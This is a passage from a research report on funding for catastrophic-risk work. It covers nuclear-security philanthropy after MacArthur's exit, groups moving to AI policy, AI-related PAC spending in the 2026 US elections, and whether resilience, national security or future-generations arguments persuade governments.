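Nearly half of the ten main organizations found at least some replacement money during this period, but most still worried about keeping up their work. A few grantees observed that women and people of color who had recently joined the field were the first to leave, partly because funding was short. The end of the program therefore undid some of what its final grants had paid for.

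The loss was serious for small groups. The Arms Control Association, which has campaigned for nuclear treaties since the 1970s, received $400,000 of its $1.6 million budget from MacArthur, according to the association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks*. The money was general support, so the association could spend it on salaries and rent, which project grants often don't cover.

### The new donors

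Longview started its nuclear program in December 2021 and hired Carl Robichaud to help run it. He had managed nuclear grants at the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation that has funded the field since 1983. Open Philanthropy gave $500,000 over two years toward his grantmaking, according to its *Longview Philanthropy — Nuclear Security Grantmaking* (2022). This was much less than the $7.7 million it had given the biodefense panel.

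Longview's first grant was $1.6 million to the Council on Strategic Risks, a Washington think tank, mainly for policies that would make a conflict less likely to turn nuclear. Longview said the program might give up to $10 million at first. But a December 2022 update in *New Nuclear Security Grantmaking Programme at Longview Philanthropy* says the amount was "to be determined as we seek new funders". FTX had collapsed the month before, though the update gives no reason for the change. Toma had assumed $10 million a year from Longview when she predicted that the gap after 2023 would be only about $5 million.

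Founders Pledge's catastrophic risks fund, which also covers biological and AI risks, is much smaller. According to Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report*, the fund had granted $3.57 million by the end of 2025, including $1.68 million that year. About $690,000 of the 2025 money went to three projects mainly about nuclear weapons. The fund received $8.25 million during 2025 and still held $7.46 million that December, so a lack of money did not limit its grants.

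Founders Pledge has moved larger sums by advising wealthy donors, who pay the recipients directly. Its *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* page lists $2.5 million in January 2024 for a project called "Averting Armageddon" at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank separate from the Carnegie Corporation. The fund's own grants for October 2026 include three totaling $250,000, on the dangers of AI in nuclear systems and on conflict in space.

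In 2025 Longview, Founders Pledge and the foundation PAX sapiens joined the Carnegie Corporation of New York in a Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers. Its first call drew nearly 500 applications, and it awarded $5.44 million to 12 projects, according to Carnegie's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026). Carnegie paid $2.985 million of this, according to its list of grants, *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026). The other funders paid about $2.45 million, or 45%.

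### How much of the gap they filled

After adjusting for inflation, private funding for nuclear policy is about $18 million a year lower than before MacArthur's exit. It was about $47 million a year then and is about $45 million now, but US prices have risen by about a third since 2017, the middle of the period behind Toma's figures, so $47 million then would be worth about $63 million today. The shortfall is close to what MacArthur's $15 million would now be worth. If the higher totals for 2017 and 2018 are right, the shortfall is larger.

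Longview believes nobody has fully replaced MacArthur's money, and the newcomers' identifiable grants fall well short of $15 million a year. Longview has made more than 50 grants, but it would need to give far more than the consortium's first round suggests to make up the difference. Carnegie now calls itself the largest philanthropic funder of nuclear security.

Requests for funding far exceed the money available. Longview counted over $68 million in promising proposals in the consortium's first call, and the funders could support 8% of that. Applicants have an incentive to ask for as much as they can, but even a quarter of the total would have been about three times what the funders could provide.

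### From preventing first use to limiting a war

Much of the older work aimed to prevent any use of nuclear weapons through treaties, control of bomb materials and disarmament. Founders Pledge has argued for spending more on what happens after the first explosion. Specialists call this period "right of boom" because it lies to the right of the explosion on a timeline.

Founders Pledge's guide for donors aims to minimize the damage from war, a goal it concedes may differ from disarmament. Since nobody knows which measures work best, it advises donors to favor neglected ones and concentrate on the great powers. Funders had given little to controlling escalation or ending a nuclear war, so a new donor's money should do the most good there.

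Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 1% chance each year that somebody uses a nuclear weapon and a 20% chance that the war then becomes all-out. If a limited war kills a million people and an all-out war kills a billion, expected deaths are about two million a year, more than 99% of them from all-out war. Cutting the chance of escalation from 20% to 18% would save almost as many lives as cutting the chance of first use by a tenth. But if preparing for a limited war made leaders about 11% more likely to start one, that would cancel the gain.

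One reader of *Philanthropy to the Right of Boom*, the EA Forum version of the argument, doubted that past spending is a good guide to neglect, because money can still go to response after a catastrophe, when it is too late to pay for prevention. The author replied that managing escalation after a limited first use of nuclear weapons is also a way to prevent the largest wars.

The Founders Pledge fund's largest nuclear grant in 2025, $400,000, followed this thinking. It pays for Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control scholar, and Kori Schake of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, to research how to end a nuclear war.

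The other donors have changed their priorities less. Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* page puts the effects of AI, missile defense and space weapons first, followed by arms control now that New START has expired. It lists escalation control and ending wars among the "other areas" the fund considers. Longview also trains experts, as MacArthur did, but looks for technically trained people who can take government posts.

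In the consortium's first round, three projects worth $1.78 million dealt with limited nuclear strikes or with stopping escalation. Three others, worth $1.56 million, dealt with the more traditional subjects of detecting warheads in orbit, strengthening the Outer Space Treaty and estimating China's stock of bomb material. Another $491,000 went to the University of Wisconsin–Madison to model the effects of nuclear war. Such modeling could matter a great deal for policy because estimates of nuclear winter vary widely. Toma cites a 2019 study that modeled a war between India and Pakistan and found that it would cool the earth's surface by 2 to 5°C, but notes that other models find much less cooling.

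### The $200,000 for talks with China

Crisis communication is the most practical example of the new approach. In "Track Two" talks, former officials and academics from rival countries meet unofficially and report back to people in government. Pacific Forum, a think tank in Hawaii, had helped run such talks with China on nuclear weapons for years. They stalled after the first Trump administration withdrew funding in 2019, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *U.S. and China hold first informal nuclear talks in 5 years*.

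In September 2023, donors advised by Founders Pledge gave Pacific Forum $200,000 for the dialogue. Founders Pledge estimates that all such programs involving the United States receive $1 million to $4 million a year from philanthropists, so the grant equaled 5% to 20% of the annual total.

The talks resumed in Shanghai in March 2024 and lasted two days. The Americans, about half a dozen of them, worried that China might threaten to use nuclear weapons if it was losing a war over Taiwan. David Santoro, the American organizer, told Reuters the Chinese delegates had answered that they were "absolutely convinced" they could win without nuclear weapons (*US, China hold first informal nuclear talks in 5 years, eyeing Taiwan*). He described frustrations on both sides, but both wanted to continue.

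American officials learned how confident well-connected Chinese experts were, or wanted to appear. The experts could not commit their government to anything, and the State Department said such meetings could not replace formal negotiations (Reuters' *US confirms informal nuclear talks with China* (2024)). But an unofficial channel became more useful that July because China suspended official arms control talks over American weapons sales to Taiwan.

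In its fundraising appeal, Founders Pledge says the only US–China dialogue on strategic nuclear issues "faced collapse due to funding gaps" until it stepped in. Given the timing, the grant probably helped revive the talks, though they had already been stalled for four years. Pacific Forum also had support from the Carnegie Corporation, which gave it a two-year general grant in December 2022, partly for research to support US–China nuclear dialogues, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Pacific Forum International* (2022). The appeal presents the $200,000 as an example of what the catastrophic risks fund does, although the money came from outside donors. In 2025 the fund itself gave Pacific Forum $250,000 to start a similar dialogue that includes Russia.

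### What arms-control specialists made of the newcomers

Most specialists wanted new funding, though people who depend on grants seldom criticize a new donor in public. Krepon wrote in *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet* that MacArthur was leaving at a bad time, when four Asian countries were expanding or improving their arsenals and American relations with Russia and China were frayed. Toma was highly confident that the existing funders would welcome newcomers "with open arms", as they had welcomed Longview.

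A minority thought MacArthur had been right to withdraw. In a comment on Todd's post, a member of the charity research group SoGive reported hearing from some experts that the foundation had kept funding work that was failing. The evaluation behind MacArthur's decision does not support such a broad conclusion, because the evaluators had studied only the strategy on bomb materials and warned against applying their findings to the whole field.

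The dispute over planning for limited nuclear war is older. Many disarmament advocates believe that talk of limiting a nuclear war makes leaders more willing to risk one. When Frank Miller, a former Pentagon official, suggested in 2022 that the United States could answer Russian nuclear use by firing a low-yield warhead into Siberia, a Common Dreams article (2022) said that people like him had "lost touch with the reality of nuclear war". The article criticized Miller, not the donors, who fund research, hotlines and negotiation rather than weapons. But the objection also applies to some of the donors' grants, such as the consortium's $680,000 for the Atlantic Council, part of which pays for war games on how limited strikes affect a conflict.

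Founders Pledge has tried to address such doubts by consulting specialists. Its *Philanthropy to the right of boom* thanks Lewis, Robichaud, the arms-control analysts James Acton and Ankit Panda, and others for reviewing it. The reviewers did not necessarily agree with it, though Lewis later designed the $400,000 project jointly with the fund's staff.

Specialists also worried about relying on so few donors. MacArthur was closing several large programs, and grantees told Inside Philanthropy (*MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down*) that the nuclear field was suffering most because it had so few other funders. Toma was concerned that new donors would pick exciting projects, neglect the institutions that employ the experts, and then have to rebuild those institutions at great cost. She also criticized funders who keep a favorite group alive on grants too small for it to do its job.

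The consortium is the donors' main response to MacArthur's withdrawal. By pooling money, its members can make larger grants than most of them could alone, and they published data on who applied and how they chose. Its second call, which closed in May 2026, offered up to $1 million per project (Global Challenges Foundation's *Call for Proposals to Reduce Nuclear Risks*). But because the members decide jointly, a group they turn down has fewer other places to apply. Nearly all of the first round's money was also for particular projects, whereas the Arms Control Association's $400,000 from MacArthur was not tied to one.

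## The move to AI policy after 2023

After 2023, several groups that had set out to prepare governments for catastrophes in general moved most of their work to AI. Longview's nuclear program also now has AI among its top priorities. Donors spent far more on elections to influence AI policy than the Bankman-Fried brothers had spent on elections to influence pandemic policy in 2022.

### How far the general groups moved

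The change is easiest to see at the Simon Institute. In July 2022, the EA Forum's entry on the institute described the organization's purpose as helping policy networks "mitigate global catastrophic risks" and mentioned a network of longtermists that it coordinated. A later version describes the purpose as international cooperation on "governing frontier AI" (the most capable systems), and its opening paragraphs no longer mention longtermists. According to Digital Watch, the institute changed its focus in 2023.

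The institute also shifted toward AI policy. In January 2023 it held a workshop on how the UN could manage the risks of biotechnology as well as AI. Its recent research covers how to design the UN's new scientific panel and its Global Dialogue on AI, and it briefs diplomats on subjects such as controlling the computing power that AI needs.

There is less evidence about the people at the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance. When Stauffer and Seifert announced the institute in 2021, its six-member board included the head of the Cambridge center on existential risk, a psychologist and a specialist in decision analysis. Only one member, Martina Kunz, worked at a center devoted to AI. The institute's job advertisement for a *Communications Lead* lists experience in technology policy as desirable, a small sign of the new focus. Giving What We Can still describes the institute's aim as reducing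 global catastrophic risks, with AI as its current work, but the institute probably doesn't advise diplomats on risks such as volcanic eruptions.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience changed less, because AI was already a large part of its program. About two-thirds of the annual spending costed in its 2021 report "Future Proof" was for computing power for AI safety and other socially useful research. The Centre still works on how government manages risk and on biological risk, including the 2025 push in Brussels for DNA screening.

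By the end of 2024 ORCG, the Spanish-speaking group, had secure funding only for its AI work.

The shift also affects who these groups can hire. The charity 80,000 Hours, which steers many people in effective altruism toward jobs, announced in April 2025 that it would focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.

### Why they moved

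ChatGPT, which made the public aware of recent progress in AI, came out on 30 November 2022, less than three weeks after FTX filed for bankruptcy. It is therefore impossible to tell from timing alone whether groups moved because AI had become more urgent or because they had lost a donor that paid for other work. The Simon Institute had reason to respond to both. About two-thirds of its early money came from the FTX Future Fund, and it later received a grant from Open Philanthropy's program on AI risk. The grant is not proof that money caused the change, since a donor to AI work would also support an institute that had already chosen AI.

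The institute's experience with officials also gave it a reason to focus on AI. Its founders had found that talk of existential risk put diplomats off. By 2024 those diplomats were negotiating a Global Digital Compact, and they went on to negotiate a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI. They needed a position on each text, so briefings were useful to them. Governments were negotiating nothing comparable on volcanic winters, and they had weakened the Secretary-General's plan for responding to global shocks of any kind.

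The British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 probably came too late to have started the shift, but it helped advocates make their case. The Future of Life Institute's *2023 Annual Report* (2025) noted that 28 nations had acknowledged there that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm. Advocates had rarely had such a statement to cite, and it carried much less risk of misunderstanding than the undefined "existential risks" in the UN's later Pact for the Future.

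Staff held their beliefs about AI before any of these events. In Toby Ord's 2020 estimates, AI accounts for about 60% of the total risk of existential catastrophe this century. 80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) explains that many of its staff already considered AI their most important priority, but had come to see it as more urgent. They argued that there was little time to influence AGI before governments settled its laws and norms, and that working on AI was probably the way to do the most good over the long term, whatever cause one started from.

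The most likely explanation for this shift is that people in the movement had long thought AI was the largest risk, and that after November 2022 both donors and officials made it easier to act on that view. ORCG is the clearest exception. It wanted to keep working on other subjects but could not find the money, so donors' priorities probably mattered more than its staff's beliefs.

### Brad Carson's route from the 2022 Act to AI

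In 2022 Carson was asking Congress to consider all catastrophes together. *Ignoring global catastrophic risk threatens American national security* (Carson and Rogers, 2022) named asteroid strikes, supervolcanoes and nuclear war as threats the government might be underrating. It mentioned AI by name only in a quotation from the National Intelligence Council, which listed "runaway AI" beside engineered pandemics and nanotechnology weapons.

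Carson later co-founded Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a 501(c)(4) that lobbies on AI and has a sister charity, the Center for Responsible Innovation. Some of their funding came from donors who also funded general work on catastrophic risk. ARI's *Advocacy with an Impact* (2025) lists Open Philanthropy as a supporter of both bodies and Founders Pledge as a supporter of the charity. Founders Pledge's *Welcoming Dr. Libbie Prescott* lists the charity among recent recipients of its catastrophic risks fund.

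ARI claims two successes in 2025: the passage of the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with sexual deepfakes, a real but not catastrophic harm, and the defeat of a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which Republicans had put into a must-pass budget bill. ARI gathered over 25,000 signatures against the ban and organized a letter from 260 state lawmakers. It believes the ban would probably have passed without its work and that of other groups. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. With a margin that wide, many senators must have had their own reasons to oppose the ban, though some may have joined the winning side only once the outcome was clear.

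In late 2025 Carson and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman, launched Public First Action to oppose Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Public First Action is a 501(c)(4) with one committee for Republicans, one for Democrats and one for both. The Bankman-Fried brothers used a similar arrangement in 2022, but Public First acknowledges its Republican committee.

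Public First Action said in June 2026 that it had raised $80 million, $20 million of it in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*. Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, had given $20 million in February. In July it gave another $20 million on the condition that Public First not use it to influence any candidate's election, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group*. The condition probably matters less than it seems, because a gift that pays for lobbying and issue advertising frees other money for elections. ARI, by contrast, accepts no corporate funding.

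In a statement on the fundraising, Stewart talked about protecting children, defending workers and keeping advanced technology from China, and did not mention catastrophe. These themes probably win more votes, but a politician elected on them has made no promise about the risks that brought Carson to the subject.

### What the money did in the 2026 elections

Even one of the AI networks is very large beside the groups it grew up among.

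| Money | Amount |
|---|---|
| Public First, 2026 elections (its own figure) | More than $63 million |
| Leading the Future, 2026 elections | At least $54 million |
| Private funding worldwide to reduce nuclear risk, per year | About $45 million |
| Protect Our Future, 2022 elections | $28.2 million |
| Founders Pledge's catastrophic risks fund, all grants to the end of 2025 | $3.57 million |
| Open Philanthropy's grant to the Simon Institute, two years | $1.46 million |
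| Launch of Global Shield | $550,000 |

The two election figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a tracker that counted only $79 million in spending across 68 seats. The tracker probably leaves out issue advertising and overheads, which a group would include in its own total.

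The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores in the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th district. Public First spent about $15 million to support him, roughly what MacArthur once gave the whole nuclear field each year, and Leading the Future spent over $8 million against him. Bores came second, as Carrick Flynn had in Oregon, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

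Leading the Future's victory may have hurt it more than it helped. After OpenAI employees protested over the race, the company's president, Greg Brockman, backed out of giving a second $25 million, NDTV Profit reported. Hashim and Irwin (2026) found in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the network reported no new donations for the third quarter. Public First's organizers attributed their June surge in donations to anger at the industry's spending.

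Both networks then mostly stayed out of the general election. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated from federal records that the networks had spent $50.7 million in the primaries, and that only 5% of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Two committees linked to Leading the Future made a late exception, spending $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, who had called her "Data Center Darline", won the race.

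Public First backed 17 congressional candidates, and 10 of them won in November. The winners included Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who had each written a state AI law. At least 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, but many of them were in safe seats.

Neither AI network's record is good evidence of what its spending achieved, because Democrats won heavily across the country and most Republicans in close races lost, whichever network supported them. Public First's best case is the primary of Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat who narrowly held off a challenger. It spent more than $1.6 million on her, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). In a race that close, the money could have decided the result.

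Voters' own views of AI probably mattered more than either network. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #85*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, cite a poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. They still consider it unclear how much AI affected the results, since more voters named other issues, such as the cost of living. Voters also rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, but people can oppose data centers because of noise or electricity prices rather than the risk of extinction.

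The new Congress will find it hard to pass a strong AI law. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats, according to *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* by Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast. They would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and 11 senators and up to 40 representatives to override a veto. Wiblin suggests attaching AI measures to must-pass bills instead, which is how the 2022 Act became law.

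On 13 November Politico reported that Carson was likely to run for president, according to Political Wire's *Leading AI Safety Advocate Likely to Run for President* (2026). McHugh, in *Leading AI safety advocate likely to run for president*, called his candidacy a major long shot and noted that he had not served in Congress since 2005. Many of the people urging him to run are effective altruists. In 2022 the movement's donors backed a former AI policy researcher who campaigned on pandemics, and by 2026 they were considering a presidential candidate who would campaign on AI.

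### Where AI has carried other risks with it

Some work on biological and nuclear risk has continued because advocates have tied it to AI. Founders Pledge has funded SecureBio, a biosecurity group, to develop protections against extreme biological risks, and lists the grant under AI-enabled biological design. The Future of Life Institute's "Artificial Escalation" project used storytelling to show how AI could worsen a nuclear crisis. Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican whom Public First supported, has introduced a bill on testing AI systems for nuclear-related risks.

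At its first meeting in October 2026, President Trump's new Super Intelligence Force commissioned a report on the risks of AI in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, according to Hashim and Irwin.

Linking other hazards to AI can produce protection that works whether or not AI is involved. A company that screens DNA orders can stop a dangerous sequence whether the customer designed it with a chatbot or copied it from a journal. But the link does not help with problems that AI barely affects, such as securing food supplies after a supereruption, a subject that already had few advocates.

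### Who still works on everything else

Founders Pledge has continued to fund work on several risks, with one portfolio for great-power conflict and nuclear weapons, one for AI and one for biosecurity. A fourth portfolio, "Experimental", covers forecasting, ideas that fit nowhere else, and "cross-hazard resilience", which is the closest to an all-hazards approach. The Centre for Future Generations in Brussels still covers biotechnology and climate interventions.

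It is less clear whether Global Shield still lobbies on every kind of catastrophe. One person associated with ALLFED, ORCG's partner on food supplies, has listed Global Shield and ORCG among groups that had to move almost entirely to AI, and has said that ALLFED and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute had to shrink. This person admits to being biased by the association and gives no figures, but the account fits what ORCG reported about its own funding. None of the groups that moved to AI appears to have moved back by the end of 2026.

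Supporters of the shift can cite Ord's estimate that AI is a thousand times as likely as a supervolcano to end humanity's prospects this century. McHugh reported that some of Carson's backers think AI might kill or enslave people before the 2028 election. For anyone who believes that, a disaster plan due in 2033 is of little use. Organizations outside this movement also work on several of the other risks. Public health agencies prepare for pandemics, and Carnegie still funds nuclear work.

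The objection is strongest for hazards without such defenders, including nuclear winter, supereruptions and the failure of several systems at once. Officials do not need a forecast about technology to take these hazards seriously, and a warning about AI does not help FEMA plan how to feed people. If FEMA's plans are late, there may no longer be anyone whose job is to press for them.

Someone who accepts Ord's numbers can still doubt that AI should get nearly all the money, because the first few advocates on a subject usually achieve more per dollar than later ones. McHugh reports that AI safety advocates often describe themselves as "not capital constrained", while ORCG could not pay for its other work. Advocacy may instead be short of people who know how governments work. The Simon Institute's small staff, for example, could not have followed both the AI talks and every disaster negotiation.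 That is a reason to hire more such people, and the cost would be small, since the money that launched Global Shield is less than 4% of what Public First spent on Bores.

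## Resilience, national security or future generations

Advocates who want a government to prepare for an engineered pandemic or a volcanic winter have to give officials a reason that fits their jobs. Most have argued that a country should insure itself, that the danger threatens national security, or that governments owe something to future generations. The argument they choose affects which office takes up the subject and what that office does.

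| Argument | Who usually takes it up | Usual result | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resilience | Central risk offices and disaster agencies | Risk registers, plans, exercises | Prevention |
| National security | Defense and homeland security committees, intelligence agencies | Threat assessments, secret plans, a place in defense bills | Hazards without an enemy; cooperation with rivals |
| Future generations | Devolved governments, environmental bodies, UN diplomats | Commissioners, duties to report, declarations | Enforcement |

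### The insurance argument

The best example of the resilience argument is the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's comparison of preparedness to an insurance policy. People buy fire insurance without expecting a fire, so a minister can accept the argument without believing that a catastrophe is likely. The argument suits the Cabinet Office, which already keeps a list of risks. It also doesn't require ministers to name an enemy or offend an industry, which probably helps explain why they accepted a longer risk assessment and new exercises.

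Fire insurance does not make a fire less likely, but the Centre says that small, inexpensive changes would both lower the chance of extreme events and improve the response to them. An emergency-planning office can do a great deal to improve the response but much less to lower the chance. Lowering the chance would require other departments to regulate laboratories, DNA suppliers and AI companies, which have reasons to resist. Response plans would also be useless after human extinction.

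Insurance is also a weak comparison because an insurer can pay for one burned house when its other customers' houses are still standing, whereas every country would need help at once after a global catastrophe. Each would have to rely largely on its own stocks and skills. A group in New Zealand has built its case on this problem.

### Food and fuel in New Zealand

Matt Boyd directs the charity Islands for the Future of Humanity. Nick Wilson, a professor of public health at the University of Otago, is a member, and the two have studied why governments neglect these risks. When a crisis in the Strait of Hormuz disrupted fuel supplies in 2026, they used it to argue for preparing for much worse.

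Wilson told Radio New Zealand that in a crisis the country would run out of imported fuel in an estimated 160 days. He suggested a refinery that could make biofuel from a crop such as canola, so that trucks could still carry food to the cities. Scoop's *Hormuz Crisis Is A Symptom, Not Story*, a press release from May, lists the group's larger requests: a public register of the weak points in critical systems, a second register of possible fixes and their costs, and a Parliamentary Commissioner for Catastrophic Risk. Boyd said officials had foresight, because the foreign ministry had modeled this scenario in July 2025.

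The government already had a resilience policy under way, with a different emphasis. In a draft briefing, DPMC (2025), the prime minister's department, wrote that natural hazards had affected half of all New Zealanders since 2022, and linked resilience to the cost of living. Boyd and Wilson used that briefing as the starting point for a broader approach in *From Disaster Response to Anticipatory Governance*. By discussing fuel and food, they could raise nuclear war without asking anyone to think about human extinction. Wilson said the national risk register did not cover nuclear war in detail.

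Boyd and Wilson gave readers interested in existential risk a larger reason to prepare. They found that some southern islands could probably grow enough food in a nuclear winter but might still lose their industry without trade. The islands therefore might not carry civilization through, although many people assume they would. Both reasons support the same measures, and the charity's name reflects the larger one.

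The group has contacted the business ministry about fuel and sent submissions to the prime minister's department. By May 2026 the group had secured neither the registers nor the commissioner, an independent post similar to those British ministers refused to create. Neglecting prevention matters less in New Zealand than in Britain or the United States, because New Zealand has no nuclear weapons to limit and no leading AI company to regulate.

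### How a danger becomes a security threat

A group of scholars known as the Copenhagen School developed the idea of "securitization", the process by which a problem comes to be treated as an emergency. According to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), powerful people justify extraordinary measures against something by identifying it as an existential threat, meaning a threat to the survival of whatever the audience values, usually a state. On this theory, a danger becomes a security issue when powerful people call it one and others believe them, so a minor danger can become a security issue and a real one can exist for decades without becoming one.

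*Emergency measures*, a comparison of terrorism and climate change, describes three steps in making an issue a security matter: naming a threat, winning an audience's acceptance and taking emergency measures. The 2022 US bill completed only part of this process. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs named the threat when it announced a bill to prepare for "Catastrophic Risks to National Security". Congress accepted the label at least enough to include the text in a defense act, but it adopted only unfunded planning duties and no emergency measures.

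The security label therefore helped the bill get through Congress but did not get it a share of the defense budget. Negotiators even dropped the review of plans for keeping the government running, although Carson and Rogers had called such plans the "last line of defense".

"Riskification", a term from Corry's *Securitisation and 'riskification'* (2012), better describes what Congress did. Corry defines a threat as a direct cause of harm, such as an enemy's missile, and a risk as a condition that makes harm possible, such as a country's dependence on one source of fuel. Riskification means treating a problem as a risk, which leads to long-term precaution instead of emergency powers. The senators used the language of threats for a policy about risks. Their examples included new diseases, biotechnology accidents, supervolcanoes and solar flares, none of which requires an enemy.

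A policy's label can still change it later. Security officials spend most of their time on hostile governments and terrorists, and they keep much of their work secret. Britain's classified risk assessment left local planners without the worst cases they were supposed to plan for. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, argues that rivalry between great powers has shaped how people talk about national security in ways that justify nuclear deterrence and obscure the goal of human survival. A government that sees a danger mainly as a contest with other countries will find it harder to accept limits on its own weapons.

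The problem is clearest with AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) collects what large companies told the US government when it asked for advice on its AI Action Plan. Amazon, for example, wrote that open markets and "technological dynamism" best served national security. If the country must stay ahead of its rivals to be safe, a rule that slows American companies looks like a danger. Advocates who describe AI as a security threat to win officials' attention can therefore strengthen the case against the rules they want. The security label also leads to different policies in different places. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), which compares the United States, the EU and China, finds that Chinese authorities treat AI threats as challenges to social stability and national development, and regulate AI comprehensively through the state.

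Sears (2020), in *Existential Security*, proposed that security policy should protect humanity instead of the state. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, doubted that this would remove the old habits of security policy. They asked who would speak for humanity, and feared that a few powerful states would present their own interests as everyone's. They pointed to Bostrom's 2019 paper on a "vulnerable world", which considers worldwide surveillance as a defense against people who might use devastating technologies. The criticism came partly from inside the field, since Hobson works at the Cambridge center on existential risk. The fear may be premature, because Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, found that no attempt to have nuclear weapons or climate change treated as an emergency for all humanity had yet succeeded.

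### Laws for people not yet born

The argument from future generations is the closest to longtermism, and it has produced the weakest obligations. The best model is the Welsh act of 2015, which requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions and gives a commissioner the power to advise and review them, but not to overrule them. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a new motorway near Newport, and the Welsh government canceled it in 2019. But the government gave cost and environmental damage as its reasons, so it is hard to tell how much she influenced the decision.

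The Welsh goals include health, equality, language and the natural environment. Even "a resilient Wales" refers mainly to healthy ecosystems. A commissioner is free to raise engineered pandemics, but a council planning a road or a school has little to do with such threats. Lord Bird's bill, which would have extended the Welsh approach, never became law, and the UN's 2024 Declaration on Future Generations is not binding.

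These texts also assume that there will be future people and call on governments to leave them a decent world, whereas the main longtermist argument is about whether those people will exist. A government could follow the Welsh model fully, cutting pollution and debt, and never consider extinction. People who do not exist yet also cannot go to court, so enforcement depends on politicians, whose short terms were the original problem.

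### Testing the messages

The closest test of a message about future generations concerned climate change. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) showed 1,654 American parents two possible climates in 2050. Some parents read a factual report, some read AI-written letters in the voice of a person living then, and some read AI-written letters in the voice of their own future child. The letters increased empathy for future generations but had no detectable effect on support for a package of climate policies or on whether parents gave a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity. Letters from a parent's own child worked no better than letters from a stranger.

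The analysis left out people who had not read both scenarios, and fewer parents remained in the letter groups (515 and 480) than in the report group (659). Those who finished the letters were probably more receptive, which would have made the letters look more effective than they were. It is therefore fairly convincing that the study found no effect, though the sample could have been too small to detect a very small one. Writing a letter may work better than reading one. Powdthavee and colleagues cite a 63-country study in which letters to future generations were among the most successful ways of raising support for climate policy.

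In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote 18 messages on six themes, showed each person several sets of four, and asked which message in each set was the most compelling and which the least. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk did worst overall. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, the closest to a security argument, had modest appeal, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest people.

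This method ranks messages against each other, so it cannot show whether the top message would change anyone's vote or the bottom one would have no effect. Trippenbach and colleagues also work for campaign and advocacy groups, including the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, and wanted to find what would mobilize people. Their ranking does fit the 2026 elections, when AI safety campaigners talked about children and workers.

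Researchers have tested the security message less. In an online experiment on climate policy with 1,155 participants, its effect varied by party, and it raised Democrats' support more than a public health message did. This result gives reason to doubt that security messages mainly persuade conservatives.

All of these tests were on the public, but most of the groups in this field talk to officials. The nearest evidence on officials is indirect. A researcher on food supplies after catastrophes interviewed nine specialists in catastrophic-risk policy, who advised tying the subject to climate change, economic growth or national security. They thought that appearances mattered less to civil servants than to politicians. Three of the seven people who answered a survey gave a ten-person advocacy team a better than even chance of a breakthrough in their country. All the specialists had some interest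 in effective altruism, and none specialized in the UN or the EU. Their advice came from experience and belief, and nobody tested it against another approach on a group of officials.

### What self-interest can justify

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, asked whether advocates need longtermism at all. They took a set of measures that included vaccines for the most dangerous virus families, early detection of pathogens, nuclear arms control and AI safety research, and put the cost to the United States at less than $400 billion over ten years. They then applied the cost-benefit test that American agencies use for road safety:

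- They assumed that the measures would cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points over the decade.
- Such an event would kill at least five in nine people, so the measures would save about 181,500 American lives on average.
- At $7 million a life, the lowest official figure, that is worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting at 7% a year for ten years.
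- About 80% of the benefit would go to Americans already alive, which is still more than the cost.

The weak point is the assumption that the measures would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points, which is a judgment. At these cautious prices the measures break even with a cut of about 0.06 points, and Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 is more realistic than 0.1. Their estimate of the danger relies on Ord's figures, which imply a risk of about 1.85% per decade. If the true risk were a tenth of that, a 0.1-point cut would mean removing more than half of it.

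Their argument about pandemics is much stronger because it doesn't depend on such a forecast. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have come about once a century. Cutting the yearly chance from 1% to 0.8% would be worth up to $32 billion a year, more than the $30 billion total that Guarding Against Pandemics failed to get from Congress.

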